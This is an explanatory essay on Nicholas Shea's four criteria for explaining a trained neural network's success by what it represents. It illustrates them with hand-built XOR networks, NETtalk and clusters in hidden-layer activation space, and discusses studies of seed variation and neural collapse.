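# Criteria for explaining what a trained neural network does by what it represents

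## Trained networks, activation space and the question of how they succeed

An artificial neural network is a system of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure adjusts the connections, example by example, until the network gives acceptable answers, without anyone specifying the rules it should follow. The trained network often gives good answers to inputs that were not among the examples, but showing that it succeeds does not explain why. One kind of explanation appeals to what the network *represents*. On this view, a network that reads text aloud pronounces an unfamiliar word correctly partly because one of its internal states represents that the current letter is a vowel.

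Explanations like this are easier to offer than to check, so we need criteria for a good one. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed four in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and developed the proposal built on them in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). Roughly, the explanation should identify a property of the network's mechanism, abstract from the details of one network, be able to apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain success on new inputs. Understanding why these criteria matter requires some facts about how networks compute.

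### A network small enough to write out

A unit takes in several numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a *weight* $w_i$, adds up the products together with a constant $b$ (the *bias*), and passes the sum through an *activation function* $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's *activation*. One common choice for $f$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. Another is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks* works through a sigmoid unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.87 and an activation of about 0.70.

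Units come in layers. The input layer holds the coded input, the output layer gives the answer, and any layer in between is a *hidden* layer. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, activity runs only from input towards output.

A hidden layer makes a real difference to what a network can compute. Take the function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold unit can compute it. Such a unit in effect draws a straight line across the plane of possible inputs and answers 1 on one side of it, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Two hidden ReLU units solve the problem. In the textbook's network, call it A, they compute

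$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and the output unit computes $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2)$. A different set of weights does the same job. In network B, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden activity in A $(h_1, h_2)$ | Hidden activity in B $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output of both |
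|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each pair in the middle columns gives the coordinates of a point in *activation space*, which has one dimension for each unit in a layer. Each input's activity is one point in this space. Here the space is a plane. A layer of 80 units has an 80-dimensional space, but distances between points work the same way. In A, the two inputs that should get the answer 1 land on a single point, and a straight line now separates them from the other two. In B, those two inputs stay apart and the other two merge. The networks give the same answer for every possible input, but they group the inputs differently in activation space.

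### Training, testing and NETtalk

Someone chose the weights of A and B by hand. For larger networks that is hopeless, and a procedure finds the weights instead. It starts them at small random values, feeds in an example and measures the error $E$ at the output, usually as the sum of the squared differences between the activations the output units have and the ones they should have. Then it nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error:

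$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. Backpropagation is the method that works out these derivatives for hidden layers, by passing the error backwards from the output. Its publication by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986 brought the field back to life after more than a decade of neglect, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*.

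The examples used to adjust the weights form the *training set*. Researchers hold back other examples as a *test set* to check whether the network has learned more than the examples it was trained on. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted, meaning that it has matched chance features of its training data. XOR cannot illustrate this because it has only four inputs, so a network trained on all of them has none left for testing.

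*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that turns written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. Text moves through a seven-letter window, and the network has to produce the sound of the middle letter, with the other six as context. The network has 203 input units (29 for each position in the window), 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Twenty-one of the output units code articulatory features such as voicing, place in the mouth and vowel height, rather than whole phonemes, and the other five code stress and syllable boundaries.

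NETtalk got 95% of phonemes right on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech after fifty passes through the text. It got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child, with no further training.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then examined the hidden units of a version trained on 1,000 common dictionary words. They averaged the hidden activity over each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter *p* sounded as /p/, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional activation space. They grouped the nearest points together, then the nearest groups, and so on until they had a tree. Its main division separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that, the vowels clustered mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound.

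No output unit means "vowel", but the training supplied the distinction indirectly, because the correct output patterns for vowels include vowel height and those for ordinary consonants do not. Shea describes NETtalk's output units as representing one phoneme each, which would make the hidden layer's division look more like a discovery than it was. The points are also averages, so some individual letters in unusual contexts could fall on the wrong side even though the averages split cleanly.

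### Vehicles, contents and a minimal syntax

Someone who claims that NETtalk's hidden layer represents the present letter as a vowel is making two claims. One is about the *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, which is identified without mentioning meaning, and the other is about the *content*, what that item represents. A researcher can know exactly which pattern of activity is at issue without knowing what it represents, or be confident that a network represents vowels somewhere without knowing where.

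Researchers still confuse the vehicle of a representation with its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people who study the mechanisms of today's networks sometimes use "feature" for a direction in activation space, which is a vehicle, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a content. Vehicles affect one another and eventually produce the output, and their contents are supposed to explain why that causal process amounts to doing the task.

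A network's activity must also do more than correlate with something to represent it. Shea observes in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that NETtalk's hidden activity correlates with many facts about the text even before training, and that correlation is no reason to say that the activity represents those facts. There is no agreement on what else is required. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that anyone who attributes content to current large models must likewise explain how that content is fixed.

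Shea first settles what the vehicles are. A *syntax*, in Shea's sense, is a way of picking out vehicles in non-semantic terms, based on how the system works. For example, an engineer can sort an ordinary computer's voltages into two types, say those below 1.4 volts and those above, because the circuits treat all voltages of the same type alike. The sorting does not depend on what the resulting 0s and 1s are about. The word "syntax" normally also suggests a grammar, in which parts combine into wholes as words combine into sentences. Shea deliberately leaves this out of the definition, because requiring it at the start would risk ruling out representation in neural networks by definition.

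A very common assumption was that the vehicles are single hidden units. The property that such a unit is supposed to represent, which is often complex, is called a *microfeature*. NETtalk gives this view limited support. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found one unit that responded only to vowels, and a few others with a clear role, but most units took part in more than one regularity.

### The same success from different weights

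NETtalk's wiring, weights and activation function fix its output for every possible input, so in one sense there is nothing left to find out about how it works. But these details describe only one network. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated their analysis on three networks with different random starting weights, the final weights were completely different, but the trees it produced were the same apart from details. They also could not find units in different networks that had the same function. A full list of one network's weights therefore explains that network's answers, but makes it look like a coincidence that the other two perform as well.

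The situation recurs in modern language models, though some runs fail and successful ones can differ in their predictions. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, varied the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, and found performance on a range of tests largely stable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text, lower being better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and three failed, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next token, a word or piece of a word. The models first converge, then diverge. Larger ones converge again late in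 training, but smaller ones never do. The puzzle is what the successful networks, especially those that also agree in their predictions, have in common if their weights have nothing obvious in common.

A sceptic can answer that they have nothing significant in common. Shea calls this the charge of "brute associationism". On this view, a network has enough adjustable weights to fit its training data, training makes it fit, and there is no more to say about how it does the task. The sceptic can grant that networks perform impressive tasks, and even that their success shows that such tasks can be learned from scratch, but denies that a network model explains how anything performs them.

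One reply to the sceptic is to count bits. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that random changes of up to 0.5 in each weight did little harm, which suggests that about four bits per weight are enough, or some 80,000 bits for the whole network. Their dictionary of 20,012 words needed nearly 2,000,000 bits, so NETtalk cannot be a copy of it. But capacity alone does not rule out something close to a stored table of the training words. At the dictionary's rate of roughly 100 bits a word, the 1,000 words of the smaller training list come to about 100,000 bits, which is not far from the network's estimated 80,000.

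Success on new words is harder to explain by a stored table, which has no entry for a word outside the training list. NETtalk got 78% of the phonemes right in the passage of the child's speech that it had not been trained on. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 common words, scored 77% across the whole dictionary, about 95% of which was new to it. Many networks have similar successes on many tasks. Shea argues that each could in principle be luck, but that luck is not a plausible explanation for all of them.

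This only partly answers the charge. It shows that fitting the training data does not fully explain the network's success, but it does not show what else does. The sceptic may say that new words are made of old letter sequences, and that similar inputs get similar outputs. This is partly right. A version of NETtalk with no hidden units, only direct connections from letters to sounds, reached 82% on the 1,000 common words it was trained on, so a good part of the task can be done without a hidden layer and explained without saying what one represents. A fuller explanation has to say which similarities between old and new inputs affect the network's output, and by what internal means.

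### The dispute in which the criteria arose

Connectionists, who from the 1980s used such networks to model human thinking, wanted to explain more than reading aloud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, philosophers took an interest because networks promised an alternative to the classical theory of the mind. On the classical theory, thinking is the manipulation of sentence-like symbols according to rules. Connectionists claimed automatic generalisation to new cases as one of the central advantages of their approach, according to Barnden's *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind that can represent John's loving Mary can also represent Mary's loving John. Symbols with recombinable parts account for that,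 and Fodor and his allies denied that networks could. Fodor also posed a dilemma, which Shea reconstructs, about the connectionist claim that mental representations are distributed. If they are distributed over neurons, connectionists are only describing how a mind is physically built. If they are distributed over other representations, such as units that stand for microfeatures, connectionists are reviving the old idea that concepts are built out of simpler ones. Shea answers that representations can be distributed over units that represent nothing.

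Another challenge came from eliminativists, who held that beliefs and desires, as everyday psychology conceives of them, have no place in a mature science of the mind. Some, notably Paul and Patricia Churchland, used connectionism to support this view. Microfeatures seemed to help their case, since the long disjunctive properties that single units respond to look nothing like the contents of ordinary beliefs. Yet Paul Churchland also defended a theory of content based on positions in activation space, and debated it with Fodor and Ernest Lepore through the 1990s. Shea thought that many attempts to assign contents to networks had gone wrong at an earlier step, by taking single units as the basic vehicles of content or by never saying clearly what the vehicles were. The four criteria are conditions that an account of the vehicles must meet.

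## The four criteria and the reasons for them

Shea published the criteria in 2007 as a numbered list. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, quotes the list in full before comparing several accounts of representation on newly trained networks. An account of a network's vehicles should:

1. capture "some underlying property of a network's mechanism of operation" that enables it to do its task (the mechanism criterion);
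2. "abstract away from individual weight matrices and particular patterns of activation" (the abstraction criterion);
3. pick out something that "may be shared by different networks trained on the same task" (the sharing criterion);
4. help to explain how the network can "project its correct performance to new samples" that were not in its training set (the generalisation criterion).

A weight matrix is the table of a network's connection weights. To "project" correct performance is to extend it from the training examples to other cases.

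Shea's 2003 thesis gives the same four conditions but puts abstraction before mechanism, because its argument starts from what is wrong with a list of weights. The published 2007 list is a little stricter about mechanism, because it omits the "could" from the thesis's requirement that the property "could be the mechanism" by which the network does its task. It is also a little looser about sharing. The thesis requires a description that "generalises to other networks", while the 2007 list requires only one that they may share. The thesis's own argument for sharing supports only the looser requirement.

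### What is wrong with a list of weights

Shea's argument for the abstraction criterion starts from the problem already seen with NETtalk: the weights of one trained network have no bearing on the success of the others. The two XOR networks show this on a small scale. Network A's output unit subtracts twice $h_2$ from $h_1$, which helps explain why A gives the right answers. Network B's output unit adds the two, and B is also right. If successful networks have something in common that accounts for their success, a description of it must leave out the particular weights.

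The criterion also covers patterns of activation. The same argument applies to them, because different weights usually produce different patterns. For example, the input (1, 1) puts A's hidden layer at (2, 1) and B's at (0, 0). Even within a single network, a new input typically produces hidden activity that no training example produced, and an explanation based on exact patterns couldn't relate it to any earlier activity. To explain success on new inputs, we have to count some different patterns as the same.

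In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that researchers had every weight and every elementary operation of networks that recognise images or play Go, and still could not explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They wanted a compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but they knew of no compact way to evaluate positions in Go. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), however, argues that we can reasonably expect a description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values, though it grants that a satisfying one may not exist for every trained network.

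A short description need not be abstract, though. Network A has only six weights and one bias, but a list of them still describes only A. The doubt that Lillicrap and Kording raised also bears on the criteria. If a network's skill consists mostly of a huge number of unrelated facts about the world, successful networks may have nothing in common that is much simpler than those facts. In that case, there may be no account that meets the criteria.

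### Why the description must still concern the mechanism

A description can easily be abstract without explaining how a network works. "It turns English spelling into sounds" leaves out every weight in NETtalk, but the sceptic already accepts that description and doubts that anyone can explain how NETtalk does this. An explanation has to concern the network's workings, which Shea takes to mean that the network's units and weights must determine whether the explanation is true of it.

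The criterion also excludes properties that are not what enables the network to do its task. For example, A's six weights add up to 3. The weights determine this total, but the network never computes it, and plenty of networks with the same total would get XOR wrong. As Shea notes, the parts of a network fix very many properties of the whole. The ones that matter are brought about by inputs and in turn bring about outputs.

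The mechanism criterion also excludes an otherwise attractive kind of explanation, the recipe used to produce the network. Lillicrap and Kording recommended concentrating on a network's architecture (the arrangement of its units and connections), learning rule and training objective, which fit on a few pages. They suggested that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Such a recipe leaves out the final weights and is the same for every network trained with it. It explains how a network acquired its ability, but not what happens inside when the network receives an input. It also doesn't explain why some networks succeed and others fail, since the three models that failed in *Through the Looking Glass* had the same recipe as the five that succeeded.

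Shea's further reason for the criterion applies to representation in general. Behaviourists explained what people and animals do without appealing to inner representations. Those who believe in inner vehicles hold that particular physical states carry the contents. This helps explain how a content can affect behaviour, and why its effects are much the same each time, because the same vehicle produces them. A theorist who assigns contents from behaviour alone gives up these explanations.

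### Several networks and new inputs

The sharing criterion is needed because a description that is abstract and concerns the mechanism might still be unable to apply to more than one network. Such a description may explain that network's success, but it cannot explain why the others succeed. If each network needs its own explanation, their common success looks like a coincidence again. Shea argues for the criterion from networks with the same architecture, but the thesis also applies it to networks with different numbers of hidden units. NETtalk had versions with 80 and 120 hidden units, so a description that assumed an 80-dimensional activation space could not cover both.

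The generalisation criterion responds to the sceptic, whose explanation covers only success on the training set. The sceptic would have no reason to accept an account of vehicles that also explained only that success.

The criterion requires only that the vehicles form part of the explanation, so content can form another part. Townsend introduces the four criteria as a test of representational explanations. More strictly, in Shea's thesis, they are conditions on a way of picking out vehicles without mentioning meaning. It is not obvious how such a description could help explain why answers to new inputs are *right*. Shea gives two conditions under which it could. The network must carry out the same operations, under that description, on the new inputs as on the training inputs, and the new inputs must have some task-relevant property that makes those operations give correct results again.

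Suppose that the vowels in NETtalk's training words all produced one kind of hidden state. A letter in a new word also produces a state of that kind, which the network then processes as it did in training. This helps explain why the network gives the output it does. Explaining why the output is correct also requires two facts about English rather than the network, namely that the new letter is a vowel and that being a vowel affects how a letter should sound. An explanation that pairs a kind of internal state with a property of the samples in this way treats the state as representing the property.

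Shea argues that the explanation must cite properties of the samples because new samples, in the relevant sense, have input codes that were not in the training data. This reason is not enough, because a new code may differ from an old one by a single letter, so the sceptic's point about similar inputs still applies. If that similarity is enough to explain the right answer, the sceptic need not mention vowels. The case for content has to rest on correct answers that similarity between codes cannot explain.

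Content also helps decide which description of the vehicles to use. A network's internal states can be truly described in many ways, each dividing them up differently. Shea treats the description that fits an explanation in terms of content as the syntax. This looks circular, since the vehicles were supposed to be identified first, but the mechanism criterion limits the problem. The chosen description must still be true because of the network's own units and weights, and once someone has found it, they can state it without mentioning vowels or anything else outside the network.

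### Two descriptions that fail

The criteria exclude some simple descriptions of a network, such as its complete weight matrix. They also exclude a description of only its input-output behaviour, which gives the function the network computes, or the task it does, but leaves out everything that happens between input and output.

| Criterion | Complete weight matrix | Input-output description |
|---|---|---|
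| Mechanism | Met: covers every connection that helps produce the output | Not met: omits everything between input and output |
| Abstraction | Not met | Met |
| Sharing | Not met: other trained networks have other weights | Met by networks that behave alike |
| Generalisation | Not met: predicts answers without explaining why they are correct | Not met: restates the success |

The weight matrix's failure on generalisation is the least obvious entry, because anyone who has the matrix and the rest of the network's specification can predict its output for a new word. But NETtalk also mispronounced some new words, and the same arithmetic produces both its right and wrong answers. Nothing in the matrix distinguishes the two, because which answers are right depends on how people pronounce English. Checking each answer against a dictionary would show which ones are right, but wouldn't explain why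 so many are.

The input-output description does not meet the mechanism criterion. The XOR networks A and B group the inputs differently in their hidden layers, and no amount of information about inputs and outputs would reveal this. Shea similarly rejects assigning contents to a network from its behaviour alone, because behaviour puts too few constraints on which contents to assign.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) makes a similar distinction for simulations of interacting agents. It calls a model "purely phenomenal" if the model lacks any account of what produces the phenomenon. A model stops being purely phenomenal when a researcher specifies which of its parts correspond to a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon. The paper also quotes a stricter requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience: the dependencies among a model's variables must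 correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

The input-output description has less detail than the matrix, but both fail on generalisation. A description with an intermediate amount of detail would therefore not succeed on generalisation just because its detail is intermediate.

### How the criteria depend on one another

A description must be abstract to be shared by separately trained networks. These networks usually have different weights, and a description that specifies exact weights is true only of networks with those weights. But an abstract description is not always shared. For example, "The hidden layer responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0)" mentions no weights or activation values, but it is true of A and false of B.

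Because the sharing criterion uses the word "may", a property can pass without being present in every network that does the task. For example, doubling the weights and bias of A's hidden units and halving the weights into its output unit produces a different network that gives the same answers and also responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Responding identically to these inputs therefore passes the criterion as worded, even though A and B do not both do so. This is reasonable as a test for candidates, since nobody knows in advance how many ways there are of doing a task. But a property can explain why a particular group of networks all succeed only if they all actually have it, and with trained networks that must be tested by experiment.

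A more abstract description can cover more networks, but the mechanism criterion limits how abstract it may be. In both A and B, a straight line separates the hidden points that should lead to 1 from those that should lead to 0. But every network of this design that gets XOR right has that property, because its output unit can only separate points with a straight line. Using the property to explain why the network succeeds is therefore nearly circular.

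Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a model with a brain, because no two brains match neuron for neuron. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes using the strictest set of mathematical mappings that still predicts one animal's responses accurately from another's. The comparison then allows for the differences between individual animals and as little else as possible, so researchers can still distinguish the brain's mechanism from alternatives. A similar rule for trained networks would be to ignore only what varies among the successful ones. That rule works only if those networks share a mechanism, which is a fair assumption about animals of one species but a doubtful one about A and B.

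An account can meet the mechanism, abstraction and sharing criteria and still fail on generalisation. For example, several networks might each have, for every word in the training list, a hidden unit that becomes active only for that word. This description is true because of how the networks' weights are arranged, leaves out the weights' values, and applies to all the networks. It also fits the sceptic's suspicion, and it does not explain any success on other words.

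Shea calls the conditions minimal, partly because, like the definition of syntax, they do not require vehicles to combine into larger ones. In a later chapter, Shea allows for a representation that means "there is a snake on the ground" but has no separate parts for the snake and the ground. In the same way, a state could represent that the current letter is a vowel without separate parts for the letter and for being a vowel. An account could therefore meet all four criteria without answering Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge about systematic thought. Meeting the criteria also does not prove an account correct. The thesis describes them as adequacy conditions, and claims only that a description that meets them is "a very good candidate" for the syntax of a network.

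## The first proposal built to meet them: clusters of hidden-layer activity

Shea proposes that the vehicles in a trained network are *clusters*, groups of points in a hidden layer's activation space that are close to one another and far from the rest. The idea came from a common practice among connectionist modellers, who grouped hidden activity by distance to find out how a network worked, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk. According to Shea, the modellers never clearly claimed that these groups were the network's vehicles.

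### Finding the clusters

The procedure applies first to feedforward networks that sort inputs into classes. A researcher trains the network to *criterion*, the point at which it classifies most of the training samples correctly, then fixes the weights and presents the samples again. For each sample that the network gets right, the researcher plots the hidden layer's activity as a point. The researcher then measures the distance between every pair of points and groups those that are close to one another compared with their distance from the rest, treating each group as one vehicle.

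Suppose that a network with two hidden units has learned to sort coloured cards into "warm" and "cool", and that seven training cards give these results:

| Card | Hidden activity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | warm |
| Red 2 | (0.85, 0.15) | warm |
| Orange 1 | (0.90, 0.85) | warm |
| Orange 2 | (0.85, 0.90) | warm |
| Blue 1 | (0.10, 0.10) | cool |
| Blue 2 | (0.15, 0.15) | cool |
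| Blue 3 | (0.60, 0.40) | warm (wrong) |

Excluding Blue 3, two cards of the same colour are about 0.07 apart, and no two of different colours are closer than 0.70. The hidden layer therefore has three clusters, although the network has only two possible answers.

The method compares distances only within one layer of one network, so it needs no absolute standard of closeness. Shea allows clusters to have vague boundaries and leaves open which grouping method to use. With the cards, any sensible method would find the same three groups. The choice matters more with a tree like NETtalk's, because cutting the tree near the top gives two large groups and cutting it lower down gives many small ones. The points in NETtalk's tree are averages, so the tree cannot show that individual letters form separate clusters.

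Shea offers two versions of the proposal. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the patterns of activity at the cluster centres, and every other pattern counts as a combination of them. If a card produced (0.875, 0.50), midway between the red and orange centres, that pattern would count as an equal mixture of the two. Different patterns are still different vehicles. In the radical version, all the points in a cluster count as one type, as an engineer counts every voltage below 1.4 volts as a 0. The description then no longer includes the difference between Red 1 and Red 2.

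The comparison with voltages is imperfect, because the next layer of a network receives the exact activations. NETtalk's output layer, for example, has to give different vowels different sounds, which it could not do if the hidden layer's activity indicated only that the letter was a vowel. Shea accepts this and allows for several levels of description, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. The modest version avoids the problem, but it does less to meet the abstraction criterion, because it still describes the layer by particular patterns of activity.

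### Why nearness should matter

Any set of points can be divided up in many ways, so Shea needs a reason for dividing them by distance. The reason comes from how one layer affects the next. If $h$ is the hidden layer's activity, $W$ the matrix of weights leading out of it and $b$ the biases, the units of the next layer receive the sums $Wh + b$. For two patterns $h$ and $h'$, these sums differ by

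$$(Wh + b) - (Wh' + b) = W(h - h').$$

If the two patterns are nearly the same, the sums are too. Shea concludes that the next layer treats nearby patterns similarly whatever the weights, and that nothing else built into the architecture guarantees similar treatment. A classifier is trained to bring together, at the output, samples that are scattered at the input, and a hidden layer can help by bringing them closer together along the way.

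The claim that a network treats nearby points similarly is generally right, but large weights magnify small differences, and the boundary between two answers can run between neighbouring points.

The equation shows that the next layer treats two patterns identically whenever $W(h - h') = 0$, however far apart they are, so the claim that only closeness makes it treat patterns alike is too strong. In the XOR network B, the hidden layer puts the two inputs that should get the answer 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The output unit adds the two activations, so it receives the same total from both points. Yet the points are 1.41 from each other and each is only 1 from (0, 0), which gets the opposite answer. In NETtalk, 80 hidden units feed 26 output units, so hidden activity can change in at least 54 independent directions without affecting the output. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*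 (2026) warns for the same reason that a standard measure of spread can penalise an image classifier for variation in directions "invisible to the classifier".

Shea recognises that a network's weights can bring distant points together. His argument is about what the architecture guarantees for any weights, but the network to be explained has already been trained, so its weights are fixed. Grouping B's points by distance gives three vehicles, while its output unit distinguishes only two cases. Nearness is therefore good evidence that the next layer treats two points alike, but a researcher also has to check the weights to be sure.

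### What a cluster represents

Once the clusters are known, Shea assigns contents to them by a rule. The rule starts with the properties shared by all correctly classified training samples whose activity falls in a given cluster. It keeps only those that are causally or constitutively relevant to the outputs, meaning that they help cause a sample to have the property an output stands for, or are part of what having that property consists in. From these, it selects the one that distinguishes this cluster from the others. When a sample's activity falls in the cluster, the network represents that the sample has this property.

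The two cards in the first cluster are red and warm in colour, and let us suppose they are also made of paper. Being made of paper is irrelevant to whether a card is warm or cool. Being warm is relevant but not distinctive, because the orange cards are warm too. Being red is distinctive, and it is relevant because it is one way of being warm. The cluster therefore represents that the present card is red.

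Here the hidden layer makes a finer distinction than the output layer. Shea also allows for hidden clusters that make a broader distinction, or that divide the samples in a different way. The contents of hidden clusters still depend on the contents of the outputs. In a network like this, the outputs get their contents from the person who trained it and decided what counts as a right answer. Training also produces the clusters, and Shea points out that NETtalk's hidden layer had no relevant ones beforehand.

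Under this rule, the network can also misrepresent a card. Suppose a new purple card produces (0.80, 0.20), which is about 0.07 from Red 2. That point falls in the red cluster, so the network wrongly represents the card as red. If purple counts as cool, the answer "warm" is also wrong. A new orange card that produced (0.88, 0.12) would also be misrepresented as red, but the answer "warm" would be right. Shea takes the possibility of such errors as a sign that the rule assigns real contents, since a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything.

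Shea considers an objection based on strange properties. If one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones, a critic could say that the first represents "red or blue or green or yellow" and the second "red or blue or green or purple". Every sample has the property assigned to its cluster, and the two properties are different. Shea replies that clusters can represent only natural properties, roughly those that appear in laws of nature, which rules out arbitrary disjunctions like these. Shea does not try to solve the problem of separating natural properties from artificial ones, because it arises throughout philosophy. One suitable theory is Ruth Millikan's, in which a kind can be real because its members are copies of one another, like the printed copies of Magna Carta.

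The critic could have used a stronger example. Blue samples are also "red or blue or green or yellow", so that property is not distinctive of the first cluster if "distinctive" means that samples in other clusters lack it. But "red or green" passes even this test if there were no green samples in training, so Shea still needs the appeal to natural properties. It is not always easy to tell whether a property is natural. Vowel letters are a short list of shapes united only by the kind of sound they usually spell, and NETtalk's hidden layer represents vowels only if being a vowel letter is a natural enough property.

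A harder problem arises when two properties always occur together in training. Shea retells a story, never published by the researchers, about a network trained to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs without tanks. It failed badly on a new batch. All the original tank photographs had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. Shea concludes that it had picked up on the wrong property. But the content rule, as stated, favours tanks as the content. Containing a tank was common to one group of training photographs, distinctive of it and directly relevant to the output, while morning light has no bearing on whether a photograph contains a tank. To give the right result, the rule must also require that samples fall in the cluster *because* they have the property.

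### How clusters could explain success on new samples

That requirement does appear in Shea's account of success on new samples. Clusters explain this success if four conditions hold:

1. The network correctly classifies samples whose input codes differ from those in the training set.
2. These new samples fall in the same hidden-layer clusters as training samples.
3. They do so because they share some property with those training samples.
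4. The property is relevant to the task.

Suppose our card network gives the right answer for a new shade of red. The explanation in terms of clusters is that the network treats the new card as it treated Red 1 and Red 2, which works again because the new card is also red. The tank network fails the test even on new photographs it would classify correctly, such as others taken on the same morning. They would fall in the right cluster because of the light, which is irrelevant to the task.

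Shea gives several examples of networks whose hidden layers picked up useful properties that were not part of the training data. Geoffrey Hinton trained one to answer questions about how members of a family were related, and its hidden activity became sensitive to features such as age and nationality. These could help because a parent is older than a child, and if everyone in a family has the same nationality, a person's nationality narrows down who their relatives can be.

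*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) describes an earlier network that learned to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. The network also received a copy of its own previous hidden activity, so it was not purely feedforward. Each word's input code was a string of 0s with a single 1 in a randomly chosen place, so all pairs of words had equally similar codes. After training, the hidden layer nevertheless separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

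This result answers the sceptic's point about similar inputs, because similar input codes cannot explain why Elman's network grouped the nouns together. The nouns are alike in how people use them in sentences. Similar words tend to follow them, so training pushes the network towards similar predictions for each.

It does not show that the network meets all four conditions, however. The groups consist of words from the network's training data. A new word would switch on an input unit whose outgoing weights training had never adjusted, so the resulting activity could not show whether the word was a noun. The only new samples such a network might handle are new combinations of familiar words. Elman also saw that the groups captured only facts about a word that stay the same across sentences, such as that "window" is a noun when it names a window, and not facts that vary, such as whether it is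 the subject.

Experiments can check whether new samples fall in existing clusters. Shea cites several studies from the 1980s to 2001 in which they often did, and others in which a network without hidden-layer clusters did badly on new samples. These networks were small, and researchers have since made similar measurements on much larger ones.

### Whether clusters form

Shea's 2007 diagram of the proposal shows two compact groups of points with a wide gap between them, a picture Townsend calls idealised. In networks with two or three hidden units, trained to sort measurements of reflected light into five colours, the points crowded into the corners and along the edges of the activation space, and there was not always a clear gap between neighbouring clusters. This may be partly due to lack of room, since two hidden units give a square with only four corners. The sigmoid activation function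 probably also contributes, because it turns any large sum into a value close to 0 or 1. When Townsend gave one such network random inputs, the points again concentrated near the edges.

Image classifiers provide much stronger evidence of clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven sets of images, and kept training them long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the points for images of the same class converged toward a single point, which is known as *neural collapse*. The class averages also became equally distant from one another. By the end, the networks were in effect choosing the class whose average was nearest to the image's point, and this was increasingly true of test images too.

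In a fully collapsed layer, Shea's procedure would find one obvious cluster for each class. The choice between the modest and radical versions would hardly matter, because every training point would be at the centre of its cluster. But these clusters are less informative than NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants, because they repeat the classes that the output layer already distinguishes and so do little to explain how the network arrives at them. The class averages are also equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs.

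The collapse also happens mainly on the training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured it with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mu_i - \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden activity for image $x$, $\mu_y$ is the average for its class, and $\mu$ is the average of all the class averages $\mu_i$. The top measures how widely each class spreads, and the bottom how far apart the classes are. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the ratio fell towards 0 for the training images but not for the test images. The test images did not collapse in any of the other combinations of network and dataset either. When Hui and colleagues used more training images, the test images spread less and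 the training images spread more.

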